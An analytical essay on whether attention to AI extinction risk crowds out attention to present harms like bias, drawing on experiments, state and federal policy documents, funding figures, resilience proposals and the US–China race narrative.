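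The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether agendas, funding and regulators are affected. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

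### Do worries add up or compete?

People who expect attention to one risk to displace attention to others argue that a committee can hold only so many hearings and an agency has only so many staff. People who expect worries to add up reply that one alarming fact about a technology makes others easier to believe. The first experiment gave this view some support, since reading about extinction also made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harms. The evidence was weaker in Study 3.

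In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the distraction argument in steps. The first step claims that talk of extinction attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. The second claims that these effects draw attention from present harms. For each effect, the philosophers ask whether it is real, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

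Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this growth than fear of extinction. Even if fear had brought in the money, some of that money could have paid for work on present problems. They conclude that there is little support for the argument that talk of extinction distracts from those problems.

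Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, so at least one of the paper's authors has a stake in the answer. The paper's reasoning is still easy to check and mostly sound. Its main weakness is that it often shows only that nobody has proved a link, which is not evidence that no link exists. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing prejudice from training data might be a priority for someone worried about bias but do nothing to prevent extinction.

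Whether campaigners have to compete therefore depends largely on the remedy. Independent audits and rules on reporting incidents could help with both kinds of harm, so campaigners could work together on them. A rule that applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would cover the largest systems but miss the kind of face recognition software that led to Robert Williams's arrest, so its supporters would have to compete with other campaigners for time to pass it.

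The GDELT news counts allow a rough check on whether coverage of risk displaces coverage of rights. If it did, coverage of rights should have recovered when coverage of risk declined. Between 2024 and the first half of 2026, the average score for risk and safety fell by more than half, but the score for rights and privacy also slipped. This is weak evidence against displacement, because the categories are broad and much else changed in those years.

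### What state committees noticed

State officials' own reports suggest that they have neglected the extinction story far more than the bias story. *Regulating AI* coded the reports that AI committees in 18 states had published, all but one of them since 2023, and compared the risks in them with those in 65 research documents that other researchers had already categorized.

| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
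|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 16% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 70% | 61% |
| AI that works worse for some groups | 17% | 50% |

The paper's text gives 13% instead of 16% for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. The correct count is almost certainly three of the 18 reports, or 16.7%, since no whole number of reports comes to 13%.

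Half of the committees discussed software that works worse for some groups, but none mentioned an AI system with goals of its own, which is the central danger in the extinction story. This is nearly the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis would predict.

This comparison doesn't show that the states gave extinction too little attention. The research documents are an unfair benchmark, as the researchers partly acknowledge, because the people who compiled them were looking for works that classify AI's risks. Such works tend to list everything, while some of the committee reports were only five pages long. The comparison also counts a passing mention the same as a chapter. And a state committee may sensibly leave weapons to the federal government.

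In these reports, benefits may compete with risks for attention more than risks compete with each other. The researchers scored how thoroughly each report covered the benefits and risks of AI in nine areas. For government services, the 18 reports earned 30 of a possible 36 points on benefits and 21 on risks. For agriculture, they mentioned no risks. Eleven committees gave economic growth as a reason for their work, though 15 said they wanted to govern AI responsibly. Of the 35 outside contributors to New Jersey's report, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups.

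International meetings provide better evidence for the distraction hypothesis. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to extinction or catastrophe, and the fourth dealt with democracy, civil rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues think this is natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits concentrate on global warming and leave air pollution to others. That defense is reasonable, but it depends on others dealing with the remaining risks.

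### What reached the law, and what got paid for

President Biden signed his executive order on AI five months after the heads of leading AI companies warned of extinction. The order covered bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs, and it also set special requirements for the largest models. As in California in 2024, officials were able to act on present harms while others talked about extinction.

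Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, has said publicly that he was wrong about the distraction argument. He thinks campaigners on AI safety and on AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts since the Biden order, even though they are generally unwilling to cooperate. Examples like these rule out the strongest form of the hypothesis, in which attention to one subject eliminates attention to the other, but they can't show how much more the order might have covered discrimination if nobody had mentioned extinction.

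Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, come closest to measuring distortion itself. They analyzed 684 federal documents on AI, both enacted and proposed, from January 2020 to January 2026. Their benchmark was a survey in which 272 experts rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy were to 24 risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. For each risk and sector, the gap is:

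(rating − 1) / 4 − share of the documents on that risk that mention the sector

Suppose the experts rate health care at 4 for some risk, which converts to 0.75, and 30% of the documents that discuss the risk mention health care. The gap is 0.75 − 0.30, or 0.45. To score each sector, the researchers square its 24 gaps, average the squares and take the square root. This discards minus signs, so a sector with unusually high coverage could in principle score as badly as one with too little. The researchers also warn that vulnerability and coverage are different kinds of quantity, so the scores can rank sectors but can't measure the size of a gap in governance.

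Relative to how vulnerable the experts considered each sector, finance and health care got little coverage, while national security and public administration got a lot. Security flaws, unreliable systems and failures of governance got more coverage than economic and environmental harms or the dangers of many AI agents interacting. This pattern doesn't fully support either camp's complaint, because the risks that got less coverage include both present harms and speculative ones.

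There are two reasons for caution. As Hung and colleagues point out, the collection mostly excludes general laws, many of which already apply to banks and hospitals, so a lack of documents about AI doesn't mean a lack of rules. Also, a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the documents after the team compared several models with human reviewers on just six of the documents.

There is less evidence on funding. Swoboda and colleagues point to continued funding for organizations that work on AI ethics, and some individual grants grew. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, a five-year grant of $570,000. In August 2023, months after extinction had become front-page news, it gave the group a three-year grant of $1.33 million, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations announced plans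 to give more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, but did not say by when.

Funding did not suddenly collapse, though foundations often plan grants long in advance and these figures can't show what they would have given otherwise. The sums are also small beside the cost of building AI. Even $200 million paid out in a single year would have been less than 1% of what investors put into generative AI in 2023. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* argues that the institutions that must absorb AI get only "a tiny fraction" of what goes into making it more capable. That claim is too vague to test, but people worried about bias and people worried about extinction could both agree with it.

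### Remedies that lack a villain

Stories might distort which remedies get attention even if they don't change how risks are ranked. Oldenburg and Papyshev read manifestos from three camps and argue that each camp narrows the options governments consider. Those who warn of extinction push for centralized control, those who want faster development reject regulation, and some critics of present harms treat reform as hopeless. Each camp describes a future that is more or less fixed unless governments adopt its solution.

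Their policy examples are mixed. They criticize the Biden order for using computing power as a trigger for regulation, because this treats danger as a matter of size and overlooks how people use a system. Yet they describe Britain's AI Security Institute as working on loss of control, misuse and bias, so one government body can evidently address the risks in two stories. They also say it is unclear how such visions reach policymakers. For now, the claim that these visions narrow policy is a plausible hypothesis supported by a few examples.

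In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for a broad set of defenses, of which making AI systems behave as intended is only one. The defense they say loses out on attention is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, which they call "the most neglected component today". For example, hospitals and power companies could get help finding flaws in their software before attackers do, and firms that make synthetic DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI.

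In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan explain why governments neglect work on resilience. It needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which the federal government handles badly. Restricting AI companies is easier because a president can do much of it alone, and it is "morally satisfying" because the burden falls on the firms that create the risk.

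Resilience makes a poor story in terms of the Narrative Policy Framework, because its heroes are thousands of administrators who update software and check orders, and it has no obvious villain. The extinction story has reckless companies, the bias story has careless police or greedy executives, and the race story has China. If stories with villains attract more attention, competition among stories will favor remedies that punish or defeat somebody. That would explain the neglect of resilience well, but the research on villains is too mixed to establish it, and dull public works also struggle to get funding in fields that don't involve AI.

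Kapoor and his co-authors called resilience neglected in the same essay that announced their new research organization, so they have an incentive to make that claim. Their case for resilience is strongest for misuse. They argue that anyone can soon download models nearly as capable as the best ones, so restricting the leading companies delays misuse by only months. The case is weaker for the central danger of the extinction story, because a superintelligence that could outwit its makers might also get past better software and stricter laboratories. People who expect such a system have reason to put prevention first, so the disagreement depends on how likely one is.

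### Does the race story push out both of the others?

The race story may threaten the other two more than they threaten each other. The extinction and bias stories both usually end with rules for AI companies, while a common version of the race story treats those rules as the obstacle. After returning to office in January 2025, President Trump began dismantling Biden's AI policies as barriers to innovation. The order that replaced them, quoted by Oldenburg and Papyshev, calls on the country to "act decisively to retain global leadership". This change weakened federal measures against both discrimination and catastrophe.

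That is the best evidence that the race story displaces the others. But Trump dislikes regulation and opposes diversity programs, so he might have revoked the same policies even if China had no AI industry. The race story may have supplied only the justification.

Other evidence suggests that talk of competition with China has not crowded out attention to other risks. States passed one law on AI in 2016, and the total had risen above 131 by 2024, according to *Regulating AI*. Congress refused to ban such laws even though supporters of a ban invoked China. In the GDELT counts, the score for economic competition and labor fell slightly between 2023 and 2026, while the score for risk nearly halved. More talk of competition apparently did not replace risk in the news, though that category is too broad to isolate China. Nobody seems to have repeated the headline experiments with stories about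 China to see whether people then worry less about bias or extinction.

If the race story does crowd out concern about other risks in Washington, unfair treatment by algorithms is probably easier to drop than loss of control of AI. Someone who wants America to win has reasons to guard powerful models against theft and to prevent an AI system from attacking American networks, and both measures also appeal to people who fear losing control of AI. Trump's remark in November 2026 that he didn't mind guardrails left room for such measures. Someone who cares mainly about beating China has less reason to take up the bias story, and Executive Order 14365 presents a state law against algorithmic discrimination as a source of false results.
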